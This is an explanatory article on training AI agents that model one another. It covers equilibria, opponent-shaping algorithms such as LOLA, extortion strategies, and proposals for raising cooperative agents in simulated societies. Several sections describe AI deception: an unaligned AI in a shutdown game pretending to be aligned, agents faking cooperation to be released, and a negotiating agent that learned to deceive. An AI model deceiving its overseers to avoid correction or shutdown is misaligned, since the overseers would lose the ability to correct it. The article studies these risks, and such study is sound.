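# Training AI agents that model one another: cooperation, equilibria and deception

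## What it means to train agents that model one another

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts its policy, the rule (usually a neural network) by which it chooses actions from what it has observed, so that rewarding actions become more likely. Single-agent training treats everything outside the agent as a fixed environment. Multi-agent training puts several learning agents into the same environment, where each agent's reward depends on what the others do. An agent does better if it can predict and respond to its co-players, the other agents in the same game or training run, whether partners or rivals. In self-play, the co-players are current or earlier copies of the agent itself.

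This training matters for AI safety because an agent that predicts others well is better able to cooperate with them and detect their lies, but also to exploit and deceive them. Which of these behaviours training rewards depends on the game, the co-players and where learning converges. Much of this has been little studied in language models. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes existing research as mostly about single agents in static, passive environments.

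### When the others learn too

The usual mathematical model of single-agent learning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a function giving the probability of each next state, and a function giving the reward. Its key assumption, as Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), is stationarity, meaning that the probabilities and rewards do not change over time. Guarantees that a learning algorithm will work depend on this assumption. For example, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring, converges on the right estimates as long as the environment is stationary and the algorithm keeps trying every action in every state.

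With a second agent, the next state and the reward depend on both agents' actions, so the co-player's policy is part of the first agent's environment. Single-agent algorithms suffice if that policy is fixed, even if it is random. But if the co-player is learning, the environment changes as it learns. Agent *i*'s best policy is a best response to the other agents' policies, π*ᵢ = BR(π₋ᵢ), so it can change when they do. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving-target problem.

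*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), another survey, traces the movement to the structured learning of the other agents, so it is not random noise. An agent can average out noise over many trials, but not the changes in a co-player that is adjusting to it. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns of an endless cycle in which each agent keeps adapting to the rest. Because the learning is structured, an agent can partly predict a co-player's next change and make use of the prediction. An agent that doesn't do this is a naive learner, which improves its own reward without allowing for its co-players' learning.

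### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard test case is a two-player game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the first player's payoff and then the second's. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) describes these four values as the most common in the literature.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
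|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the second defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So the first player does better by defecting whatever the second does, and because the game is symmetric, the same is true for the second player. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. This makes the game a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly than if everyone cooperates.

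A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. In the table, only mutual defection qualifies, because a player who switches to cooperating drops from 1 to 0. From mutual cooperation, either player can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. When only one player cooperates, that player can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. Choosing at random does not help, because any probability of cooperating lowers the player's own expected payoff.

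A policy that works well against a co-player can do badly once that co-player changes strategy. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues imagine a co-player that cooperates at random a quarter of the time. With the same payoffs, defecting against it earns 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2 per round and cooperating earns 0.75, so a learner rightly settles on defection. Then the co-player switches to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. The learned policy now earns about 1 per round, while steady cooperation would earn 3.

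Tit for tat makes sense only because the players meet again. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability δ. Under grim trigger, a player cooperates until the other defects once, and then defects forever. Two such players expect a total of 3/(1 − δ) each. A player who defects against grim trigger gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever δ is one half or more. Tit for tat is more forgiving and needs a δ of at least two thirds to sustain cooperation; below that, an opponent profits by alternating between defection and cooperation.

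Cooperation is then an equilibrium, but so is constant defection, since neither player gains by being the only cooperator. Many others lie between. By the result that game theorists call the folk theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) presents it, the share of rounds in which both players cooperate can take any value from none to all in some Nash equilibrium. (The players must expect to go on meeting. If they know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the start. People do not seem to play this way. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, and the pair did not stick to defection.)

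So the theory does not settle which equilibrium two learners will reach, a problem known as equilibrium selection. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, name it and non-stationarity as the two main difficulties in training agents that learn separately in a shared environment. In practice the outcome has tended to be poor. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, cite experiments in which standard learning algorithms arrive at mutual defection in repeated games, although cooperative equilibria exist. They also note that each player may aim for an equilibrium that slightly favours it, and the resulting combination of strategies may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome. An agent facing a copy of itself has a separate argument for cooperating, even in a single round, because its own choice is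 evidence of the copy's.

No single policy is best against every co-player. Glynatsi and colleagues ran 195 strategies through about 45,600 computer tournaments and found none that did well in all conditions. Strategies tended to do best when their rate of cooperation matched the average in their tournament. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring an agent's character from its trained policy. The agent may cooperate because cooperation was rewarded with the co-players it happened to have, and would have learned to behave differently with others.

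### Three ways of modelling another agent

The most direct way to model a co-player is to predict its next move. Fictitious play, an algorithm from 1951, counts how often the opponent has made each move and plays the best response to those frequencies. This works against an opponent with fixed habits but fails once those habits change. Later methods learn a model of the opponent and update it when they detect a change in its behaviour. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that these methods don't account for an opponent that is itself reasoning about the agent.

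An agent can instead predict how a co-player will learn, including how its own actions will affect that learning. For example, if the agent punishes defection now, the co-player may defect less often after its next update. An agent trained to take this effect into account is called learning-aware, and acting to steer what a co-player learns is called opponent shaping.

Predicting what a co-player believes is harder, because its beliefs may include beliefs about the agent doing the predicting. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes this as recursive reasoning. Suppose an opponent thinks the agent will pick from a few simple strategies. Those strategies are level 0, and the opponent's best response to them is level 1. An agent that foresees this and works out its own best response is at level 2, and so on. Someone has to specify the level-0 strategies in advance, and adding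 levels soon requires a lot of computation. Researchers also commonly assume that the other agent is rational, meaning it picks the best action given its beliefs, but a half-trained neural network may well not do that.

### Nearly aligned agents and a bad joint outcome

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds that an aligned system should also respect social norms and ethical constraints. Under both definitions, alignment is a relation between a system and people. Cooperation among AI agents is different, and an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld shows how much the two can differ.

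Two agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7 for its own part. The quality of the whole service, *q*, is the lower of the two levels, and people want it to be high. Each agent's payoff is *q*, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower level or 2 if the levels are equal. The agents therefore have an incentive to provide what people want, with a slight extra incentive to undercut each other.

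If both agents are at 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. If one drops to 6, overall quality falls to 6, but that agent takes the whole bonus and gets 6 + 4 = 10. The other gets 6 and would do better to match or undercut. From a tie at any level *q* above 0, going one lower changes an agent's payoff from *q* + 2 to (*q* − 1) + 4, a gain of 1. The undercutting stops only when both are at 0, where each gets 2 and an agent that raised its quality alone would get 0. This is the game's only equilibrium. It is the worst result for the people who wanted the service, and the agents get 2 each instead of 9. Conitzer and Oesterheld say that typical learning algorithms, each optimizing only its own agent's payoff, would converge to it.

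Quality still descends to 0 when the agents' goals are almost perfectly aligned with human goals. If quality ranges from 0 to 700 instead of being on a scale of 7, the bonus of 4 is under one per cent of the range, but undercutting by one step still gains 1. The descent occurs because half the bonus exceeds one step of quality, regardless of how close the agents' goals are to human goals overall. The result does depend on the agents meeting only once. If they met repeatedly, grim-trigger threats could keep quality up, but there would be many equilibria to choose among.

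Agents can also cooperate without being aligned. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of pricing software. People generally want firms to compete on price, so two pricing algorithms that learn to cooperate with each other have learned to collude against customers. So finding that trained agents cooperate is not, by itself, evidence that they are aligned.

In a narrow setting, equilibrium can serve as a definition of alignment. Cai and colleagues describe methods that set two language-model policies against each other and score them by which answers people prefer. In the basic version of this game, the equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. Whether it is aligned in the wider sense depends on how good people's comparisons are.

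### Deception and its possible victims

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) adopts a definition from philosophy, in which to deceive is to intentionally cause another to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe. Because it is contentious whether AI systems have mental states, the paper defines belief and intention in terms of behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it known the proposition was false. An agent intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting, so that it would have chosen differently had the effect already been in place. Under these definitions, agent S deceives agent T about a proposition if S intends to bring about T's decision, T believes the proposition, the proposition is false, and S does not believe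 it.

The main example is a small war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the defender knows which. It can hold its ground or retreat. The attacker sees the defender's move, but not its type, and decides whether to attack. The defender gets 2 points if it isn't attacked, plus 1 point for the move that suits its type, which is holding if strong and retreating if weak. The attacker gets 1 point for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone. In one Nash equilibrium, the defender always holds, and the attacker attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak defender gets 2 points by bluffing that it is strong, but would get only 1 by retreating. The attacker gets its point nine times in ten by staying away, because the defender is usually strong.

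In the tenth case, all three conditions hold. The weak defender holds its ground to prevent an attack. The attacker acts as though the defender were strong, and would have attacked if it had known the defender was weak. The defender behaves the same whether it is strong or weak, so by the behavioural test it does not believe it is strong. The definition excludes honest mistakes, such as a tennis umpire wrongly calling a ball in, and honest messages garbled by noise.

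The bluff in this example is part of an equilibrium, so a learning process that converges has no built-in tendency to remove it. The defender only needs to predict correctly what the attacker will do, and doesn't need a model of the attacker's beliefs. A weakness of the definition is that it treats belief as all or nothing, so an attacker who knows that one defender in ten is bluffing still counts as deceived. Ward and colleagues concede that a continuous measure might be more precise, and that behaviour may not reveal beliefs and intentions at all.

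It also matters who ends up with the false belief. That may be a co-player, like the attacker in the war game. An earlier paper, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), mentions a negotiating agent that learned to deceive through self-play, though nobody had designed it to. The deceived party may also be an outsider, someone the agents affect but who has no part in the game, such as a customer of colluding sellers. Collusion harms customers in any case, and it becomes deception if the sellers also lead them to think the prices are competitive.

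The agent being modelled may also be the trainer, the person or process that judges an agent's behaviour and decides what happens to it. The 2022 paper models a similar case as a shutdown game. An AI is aligned or unaligned with equal probability, and its human overseer cannot see which. An aligned AI gains 1 point by helping people and loses 1 by not helping, while an unaligned AI loses 1 by helping and gains 1 by not helping. Either kind gains 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. The human gains 1 for the right decision and loses 1 for the wrong one. In equilibrium, the AI always helps, and the human would shut it down only if it did not. The unaligned AI gets 9 points by pretending to be aligned and would get −9 by not helping. Because both kinds of AI behave the same way, the human learns nothing from watching and averages 0 points, compared with 1 if the AI were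 honest.

Fixing one of these deceptions may not fix the others. Playing against many liars may teach an agent not to be fooled by its co-players, but its reward still doesn't depend on what the trainer believes. Deceiving the trainer is probably the most serious of the three, because the trainer would otherwise correct the fault.

Any setup that trains several agents together therefore raises four questions. Who models whom, and does the model predict actions, learning or beliefs? How do the results compare with single-agent training? Without that baseline, a change in behaviour could come from the task rather than from the other learners. Which equilibrium does training reach, or theory predict, when the same game may have both a cooperative one and a ruinous one? Could the agents deceive one another, an outsider or the trainer?

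## A proposal to raise cooperative agents in a simulated society

One hope for multi-agent training is that a society of agents could teach its members to behave well, so that nobody would have to write down what good behaviour is. The pseudonymous writer ozb expresses this hope directly in "Half-baked alignment idea", a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post reports no experiment, and ozb admits to not having thought the idea through. But the post and the discussion that followed contain a complete argument and objections that expose most of its weak points.

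The proposed simulation would use reinforcement learning to train agents of widely different intelligence in one world. There is enough food for everyone, but no agent can get it without help. In the simplest version, the other agents vote on whether an agent may eat. Any agent can expect to meet a much smarter one eventually, and a group of weaker agents can defeat a stronger one. An agent's reward depends on whether others choose to help it, not on a trainer's score for kindness, so it has to predict how others will behave and what they will think of its behaviour.

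An agent trained alone to get the same food would have no reputation to protect. To make it considerate, the trainer would have to define considerate behaviour and reward it, which ozb wants to avoid.

### Why cooperation might become sincere

The argument has four steps:

1. Cooperation pays, because agents can get food only with others' help.
2. Altruism is costly to fake, so agents end up with some of the real thing.
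3. Agents learn to detect liars and punish them, which makes faking costlier still.
4. The habit carries over to people. The agents have learned to respect weaker agents because they want stronger ones to respect them, and humans will be among the weaker agents they meet.

The design guarantees the first step, but the argument depends mostly on the second. A pretender presumably has to work out in each situation who might be watching and what they would conclude, while a sincere agent does not. ozb cites human evolution as the precedent, and adds that sincerity should be most advantageous where cooperation is very beneficial and resources are not scarce, which are both conditions the simulation's designers can arrange.

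Humans are a weaker precedent for this proposal than they seem. *Blog post review* (2022), an essay on the Bayesian Investor blog about a related proposal, accepts that people mostly learn their altruism. But the learning also relies on inherited nudges that may have taken half a billion years to evolve, and nobody knows how hard they would be to reproduce in an AI. Human liars also face other humans of roughly their own ability, whereas a very intelligent agent in the simulated society is surrounded by agents it can easily fool.

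ozb has a partial safeguard against this. Training would include cases in which the smartest agent around later meets a smarter one, which treats it as it treated the weak. Agents might also be "reincarnated" without knowing how intelligent they will be next time. This gives a clever agent a reason to treat weaker ones well, but the reason lasts only while it expects something smarter to come along.

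### Cheats, copies and misunderstandings

The most persistent critic in the comments pointed out that this society rewards agents for convincing others that they are cooperative. Each new trick would work until other agents learned to spot it, and the likely result is a population of skilled liars who suspect everyone. ozb agreed that there would be an arms race, as there is among humans, but replied that agents who escape it and really cooperate do even better. This reply does not explain how agents would escape, since any agent that stopped checking its partners would be the first to be fooled by the next trick.

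The critic later suggested that the race would end in an equilibrium with a stable share of cheats. A simple model that game theorists call an inspection game shows why. Suppose an agent gives up 1 point to check a partner and saves 20 by catching a cheat. Checking is worthwhile only if more than one partner in twenty cheats. Suppose a cheat gains 2 points if the partner does not check and loses 8 if it does. Cheating is worthwhile only if partners check less than a fifth of the time. In equilibrium, agents cheat in 5 per cent of encounters and check in 20 per cent. Doubling the penalty to 16 points lowers the rate of checking to 11 per cent but leaves cheating at 5 per cent, because the share of cheats depends only on how many points an agent loses by checking and saves by catching a cheat.

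ozb accepted that some cheats would remain, and claimed only that this equilibrium could be made better than any other plausible one. This concedes the objection. A human society can live with a few cheats, but developers would take individual agents out of the simulation and give them real work. A cheating rate of 5 per cent could mean that one agent in twenty always cheats, or that every agent cheats one time in twenty.

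The critic also raised the case of an agent that plays tit for tat except when it can get away with defecting. Strategies like this appeared in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a society of unequal intelligence, such an agent would cheat only those not smart enough to notice. The critic's general point was that smart agents will know deception is an option. ozb replied that this will always be true, and that no other approach seemed to keep deception from overwhelming the attempt at alignment. Even if that is right, the problem remains, because an unnoticed defection earns more reward than cooperation and training therefore strengthens it, much as self-play taught a negotiating agent to deceive. Another commenter proposed letting agents inspect complete logs of one another's thinking. The critic answered that if anyone could read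 an AI's thoughts that reliably, developers could train on them directly and would not need the society.

A clever agent might also build a swarm of simple, loyal AIs and have them vote for it. ozb called this a legitimate point and compared it to a politician who favours immigration to win the immigrants' votes. The tentative reply was that agents might not try this because it is not a valid strategy in the simulation. But an agent that never had the option in training has not learned to refuse it. The commenter who had proposed the logs gave a better answer, which was that AIs should have only the authority that humans entrust to them, so extra AIs would bring no extra votes. This blocks the swarm, but it makes humans the final judges and so gives up some of the independence that made the society attractive.

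Tit for tat also copes badly with mistakes. Suppose two agents play it with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If one misreads a cooperative move as a defection, it retaliates, and the two then take turns defecting until the next error. With rare but continuing errors, equally likely in both directions, each agent averages 2.25 points a round instead of 3. ozb's design includes a bias towards cooperation, which recovers much of this loss because agents that overlook some apparent defections soon return to cooperating. But if an agent forgives more than a third of defections, its co-player profits from defecting occasionally. Each defection gains 2 points at once, and the chance of losing 3 in the next round is below two thirds, so the expected loss is less than 2.

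So the bias is a reasonable answer to quarrels among agents, but it does not address the critic's main worry, that an AI might mistake a harmless person for a liar and think itself justified in retaliating. The critic would prefer an AI that does not hurt humans whatever it believes about them.

### When training ends

An agent that keeps learning after training may discover that it can do well without cooperating. ozb proposes splitting the agent in two. The simulation would train a "conscience", which then stays fixed and sets goals for a separate "brain", perhaps a language model, that keeps learning. The critic agreed that this removes the danger of the agent unlearning cooperation. But a fixed conscience can still misapply what it learned. It was trained where resources were plentiful and cooperation was nearly always beneficial, so it may behave differently where resources are scarce.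 It also has to recognise which things in the real world count as agents.

ozb conceded that agents raised to oppose aggressors could count humans among them, because people switch AIs off. A revised proposal therefore has two kinds of simulated agent. Some can be copied and restored after death, while others, which represent humans, cannot, and every agent loses reward whenever one of the human stand-ins dies. The critic welcomed this rule but noted that it makes the rest of the proposal nearly redundant, because designers who could specify harm to humans well enough to penalize it would hardly need a simulated society to teach agents to avoid it. ozb replied that the penalty covers only killing, and that the general bias towards cooperation must prevent lesser harms. Protection from those harms therefore still depends on the agents' cooperation being sincere.

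### Hiding the trainer

The critic also objected that if developers check whether an agent is cooperative enough, the agent needs to fool only them, not the smarter agents around it. ozb's design does not reward fooling the developers during training, because the other agents decide who eats. But developers still have to choose which agents to release, and an agent that knew this would have a reason to pretend to be cooperative.

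Jake Cannell had already proposed a way to remove that reason in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), a post also known as "LOVE in a simbox is all you need". A simbox is a closed virtual world in which agents grow up, compete and cooperate without knowing that it is a simulation. Panels of human judges watch from outside and score the agents' altruism. In one possible final test, the agent that dominates its world acquires magical powers and must either give its life to resurrect and empower all the other agents or keep permanent power while they stay dead. Because the agent believes this world is real, its choice should show what it would do with real power.

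To produce altruism, ozb relies on rewards that make cooperation advantageous. Cannell's agents instead start out selfish, with a drive to increase their own control over the future, and learn to model others by living among them. The design then connects each agent's learned model of what others want to the agent's own goals. The agent needs time to learn enough about others before this happens, but if it happens too late, the agent may already be selfish and powerful.

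The proposal hides the judges from the agents so that the agents have no motive to impress them. It also keeps the judges' scores out of the agents' reward so that training does not teach the agents to impress the judges by accident. But developers would use the scores to decide which designs to develop further. Over many rounds, this selection could favour a design whose agents merely look altruistic, even though no agent aimed for a high score. This effect is probably weaker than that of rewarding agents directly for their scores.

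The Bayesian Investor review argues that if training reproduces human altruism, it will probably also reproduce virtue signalling, a drive to appear good that is hard to tell from real altruism. Judges would therefore need to examine the agents' internal states as well as their behaviour. Cannell expects them to do so, partly by reading the agents' inner monologues. The reviewer is unsure that people could understand these monologues, especially if security requires keeping nearly all human literature out of the simulation.

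### What the agents must not know

The agents must lack even the concepts of computation and simulation. Cannell therefore suggests historical or fantasy worlds with simple technology, where magic replaces dangerous inventions. He thinks religion is a bigger problem than escape. If an agent believes that a god rewards kindness after death, it has a selfish reason to be kind, and the judges learn little from watching it. The designers would have to create cultures without such beliefs, or with gods who judge people on something unrelated to altruism. Most human cultures have believed in some form of divine judgement, though Cannell finds Confucianism and Greek philosophy encouraging. According to the review, this worry goes too far in expecting AIs to resemble humans.

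The two proposals conflict over what agents should believe about being judged. ozb wants agents to learn that they never know who will judge them. That belief may restrain a selfish agent for as long as the agent holds it, but it also makes the agent's good behaviour useless as evidence of its character. Cannell wants that evidence, so his agents must believe that nobody is judging them.

Models trained on human text cannot meet this condition, because that text describes computers, simulations and the testing of AI systems. In the comments on Cannell's post, beren argued that excluding this knowledge would mean giving up the internet as training data and recreating something like the history that produced it, which would be very expensive. Cannell answered that an agent might need about 20 years of experience, which parallel training could compress a hundredfold, to roughly ten weeks. He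 advised readers to "completely forget LLMs" (large language models), since he expected general AI to come from brain-like agents that learn in virtual worlds. Another commenter, janus, replied that language models gain much of their ability from knowledge that human culture has already compressed into text, and that nobody had yet shown how simulated agents could learn a language from scratch.

Events have supported janus's view, since the leading AI systems are still built on models trained on vast amounts of human text. Developers could restrict a model to text from before the invention of computers, but it would have far less to learn from, and it could still learn the idea of being tested because much of that text concerns divine judgement. With ordinary language models, developers can only try to make tests hard to recognize, which is a much weaker safeguard than using an agent that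 has no concept of a test.

Even a perfect simbox would not test the agent that is finally released, because the plan is to find a good design in simulation and then train it again in the real world. The released agent would know about computers, developers and tests, so its developers would be relying on results from agents that did not. It would also have to extend its concern to humans. One commenter imagined a civilization of spiders raising an altruistic human in a simulation full of other humans, and doubted that the human's values would suit spiders. Cannell replied that many people extend their empathy to animals and that the spiders would simulate spiders anyway. Empathy for animals shows that broad empathy is possible, but not that training would reliably produce it.

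The Bayesian Investor review finds the approach promising but expects it to fail by default because computing costs would make it uncompetitive or lead developers to release agents after too little testing. The review suggests that a simulated village might be enough to expose many kinds of psychopath, but that a larger society would be needed to show how an agent treats outsiders.

### Claims that an experiment could test

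Experimenters could test several of the claims without human-level agents. If the society teaches respect for the weak, its agents should treat weaker newcomers better than equally skilled agents do that trained alone or only among equals. If their altruism is sincere, they should behave the same when no other agent can find out what they did. After training, experimenters could also make food scarce, introduce an unfamiliar kind of agent, or let agents copy themselves for the first time, and see whether the agents still cooperate.

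The claim that altruism is hard to fake implies that undetected cheating should not increase as agents become more capable. To check this, experimenters would need their own record of every defection, since the agents' accusations would miss successful cheating. They could also test later agents against detectors saved from earlier in training, to see whether honesty or skill at deception had improved. Whether agents that notice cheating report it or copy it would also matter.

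An obvious experiment in the simbox is to tell some agents about the judges and withhold this from otherwise identical agents. If the informed agents behave better, the difference measures how much of their good behaviour is meant to please the trainer.

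## Agents that anticipate how others learn: LOLA and its successors

In ozb's simulated society, agents would have to discover by trial and error that their behaviour changes how others treat them. One family of algorithms instead builds opponent shaping into the learning rule, so that an agent steers what its co-players learn. Most tests use small games with known payoffs, which makes the results easy to interpret. The agents learn to cooperate with co-players that also use opponent shaping and to exploit those that only adapt.

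### The extra term in LOLA

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first of these algorithms, known as LOLA. Suppose agent 1's policy has parameters θ₁ and its co-player's policy has parameters θ₂. V₁(θ₁, θ₂) is the total reward that agent 1 can expect when the two policies meet, and V₂ is the co-player's. A naive learner holds θ₂ fixed, works out which small change to θ₁ would raise V₁ fastest, and takes a step in that direction:

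Δθ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁

Here ∇₁ means the rate of change with respect to θ₁, and δ is the size of the step. LOLA goes further:

1. It predicts the co-player's next update, on the assumption that the co-player is naive: Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂. This update depends on θ₁, because agent 1's behaviour affects what is rewarding for the co-player.
2. It estimates agent 1's reward after that update. For a small step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁ + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁. The added part is the co-player's change multiplied by how much such a change helps agent 1.
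3. It works out how Δθ₂ in this estimate varies with θ₁, and so obtains the naive step plus a new term:

Δθ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

If each agent has a single parameter, the new term multiplies how much agent 1 gains when θ₂ rises by how much a rise in θ₁ strengthens the co-player's incentive to raise θ₂.

Foerster and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 for a lone defector and −3 for a lone cooperator. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the co-player's by 2. In a single round, agent 1 cannot change the co-player's incentive, so the new term is zero.

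Each round counts 0.96 times as much as the one before. Let *r* be how much more likely agent 1 is to cooperate after the co-player cooperates than after the co-player defects. By cooperating now, the co-player loses 1 point and gains an expected 0.96 × 2 × *r* = 1.92*r* from the next round. Raising *r* strengthens the co-player's incentive to cooperate, and cooperation becomes worthwhile once *r* exceeds about 0.52. The new term therefore pushes agent 1 towards reciprocity. A naive learner facing a constant defector is not pushed this way, because it treats the defection as permanent and any cooperation as a loss.

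### LOLA against naive learners

In the experiment, each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round because they defected almost constantly. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and played tit for tat with a probability of 81 per cent. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled games, LOLA pairs averaged −1.17 and naive pairs again averaged −1.98.

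Foerster and colleagues also matched the two kinds of learner against each other. The table shows the average reward per round for the agent named in each row.

| | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA agent** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent did better with LOLA than with naive learning, whether its co-player was a naive learner or a LOLA agent. The naive learner also benefited from meeting a LOLA agent, scoring −1.54 instead of −1.99, but the LOLA agent gained more. A second-order LOLA agent, which expects its co-player to use LOLA, got only −1.17 against an ordinary LOLA agent. This suggested that LOLA was hard to exploit, although Foerster and colleagues warned that a broader search might find a way to exploit it.

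LOLA also worked with neural networks in the Coin Game, where two agents move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, or about 60 per cent when they had to infer the other agent's parameters from its behaviour.

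### Arrogance

LOLA can also leave both agents worse off. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) shows this with two riders who face opposite ways on a tandem and pedal with forces *x* and *y*. The first rider tries to minimize (*x* + *y*)² − 2*x*, and the second (*x* + *y*)² − 2*y*. Each would like to pedal forwards, but both do badly if their forces don't roughly cancel out.

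Naive learners settle where *x* + *y* = 1, and their losses average 0. Two LOLA agents at the same point each predict that if they push harder, the other will ease off, so both push harder. With a learning rate of 0.1, they settle at *x* + *y* = 4/3, where their losses average 4/9. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

An older method, LookAhead, predicts the co-player's next step and responds to it without trying to influence it. LookAhead agents stay at *x* + *y* = 1, but they mostly defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Letcher and colleagues therefore combined LookAhead with LOLA in Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS). SOS applies LOLA's shaping term in full unless it conflicts with LookAhead's direction, in which case SOS reduces it. SOS also fades the term out as the agents approach a resting point. Letcher and colleagues proved that SOS converges to a stable resting point if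 it starts close enough to one and takes small enough steps. SOS agents averaged a loss of 0 on the tandem and matched LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma.

Researchers suspected that the arrogance arose because a LOLA agent assumes its co-player is naive, even when the co-player is another LOLA agent. An agent could instead assume a LOLA co-player, then a co-player that itself assumes a LOLA co-player, and so on, but these predictions may never converge. In the tandem game with a learning rate of 1, they roughly double with each added level.

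In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) avoid this regress by training two neural networks to produce the agents' updates, until each update is the right one given the other. This made learning more stable in several games. But they also proved that agents that accurately predict each other's updates can still move away from the tandem game's stable points. Correcting the agents' models of each other therefore does not remove the arrogance, which seems to come from trying to shape the other agent's learning.

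Arrogance can lead to heavy losses in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and lose 100 points each if neither swerves. Going straight makes most learning opponents swerve, but two agents that both try it will crash. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), pairs of LOLA agents averaged about −86 points. Willi and colleagues found that LOLA agents crashed when they used the approximation in step 2, but swerved when they calculated the reward exactly and assumed that the co-player learns in large steps.

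LOLA is also hard to scale up. Its new term involves a second derivative for every pair of parameters, one from each agent. That is 25 for two policies of five numbers each, but a trillion for two networks with a million parameters each. Programs can avoid computing each one explicitly, so noise is probably a bigger problem than their number. Estimates of second derivatives from sampled games vary widely, which makes learning unstable. LOLA also requires the co-player's parameters or an estimate of them, and it anticipates only one or a few of the co-player's learning steps.

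### Extortion

An agent that looks further ahead can gain much more from a learner. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that a player can force an unequal split of the gains, which they call extortion, with a fixed strategy that remembers only the last round. The co-player's best reply is to cooperate fully, even though the extortioner takes the larger share.

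The worked example uses the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The extortion factor is 3, so the extortioner's target gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times the co-player's gain. The table shows how to construct the strategy.

| Last round | Extortioner's gain over 1 | Co-player's gain over 1 | Extortioner's gain minus 3 × co-player's | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
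| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the co-player cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The chance in the last column is 1 if the extortioner has just cooperated, or 0 if it has just defected, plus one twenty-sixth of the number in the fourth column. Over a long game, the extortioner must switch from cooperation to defection about as often as it switches back, so the amounts added average out to zero. The numbers in the fourth column must then average zero too, so the extortioner's average gain is three times the co-player's, whatever the co-player does.

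A co-player that always defects soon brings both players down to 1 point a round. If the co-player always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 out of 11 rounds and defects in the other 4. The extortioner then averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 ≈ 3.73 points and the co-player (7 × 3)/11 ≈ 1.91. Always cooperating thus earns the co-player nearly twice as much as always defecting, but both players would get 3 under mutual cooperation. Tit for tat belongs to the same family of strategies, with an extortion factor of 1.

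Press and Dyson distinguish between two kinds of victim. An "evolutionary" player makes whatever small changes raise its own score. In their simulations with an extortion factor of 5, such a player always ended up giving the extortioner its maximum score. A player with a theory of mind understands that the extortioner may change its strategy, so it can refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms. Refusal hurts both players, and it works only if the extortioner is still watching the game.

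### Treating a whole learning run as one game

Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), developed by Lu and colleagues, learns such strategies without LOLA's second derivatives. It treats a co-player's whole learning run as one long game, in which each move is the choice of a policy for an entire episode of the underlying game. After each move, the co-player updates its own policy and M-FOS chooses again. M-FOS tries to maximize total reward over 100 such moves. Ordinary reinforcement learning can do this by trial and error, because the co-player's learning is now part of the environment.

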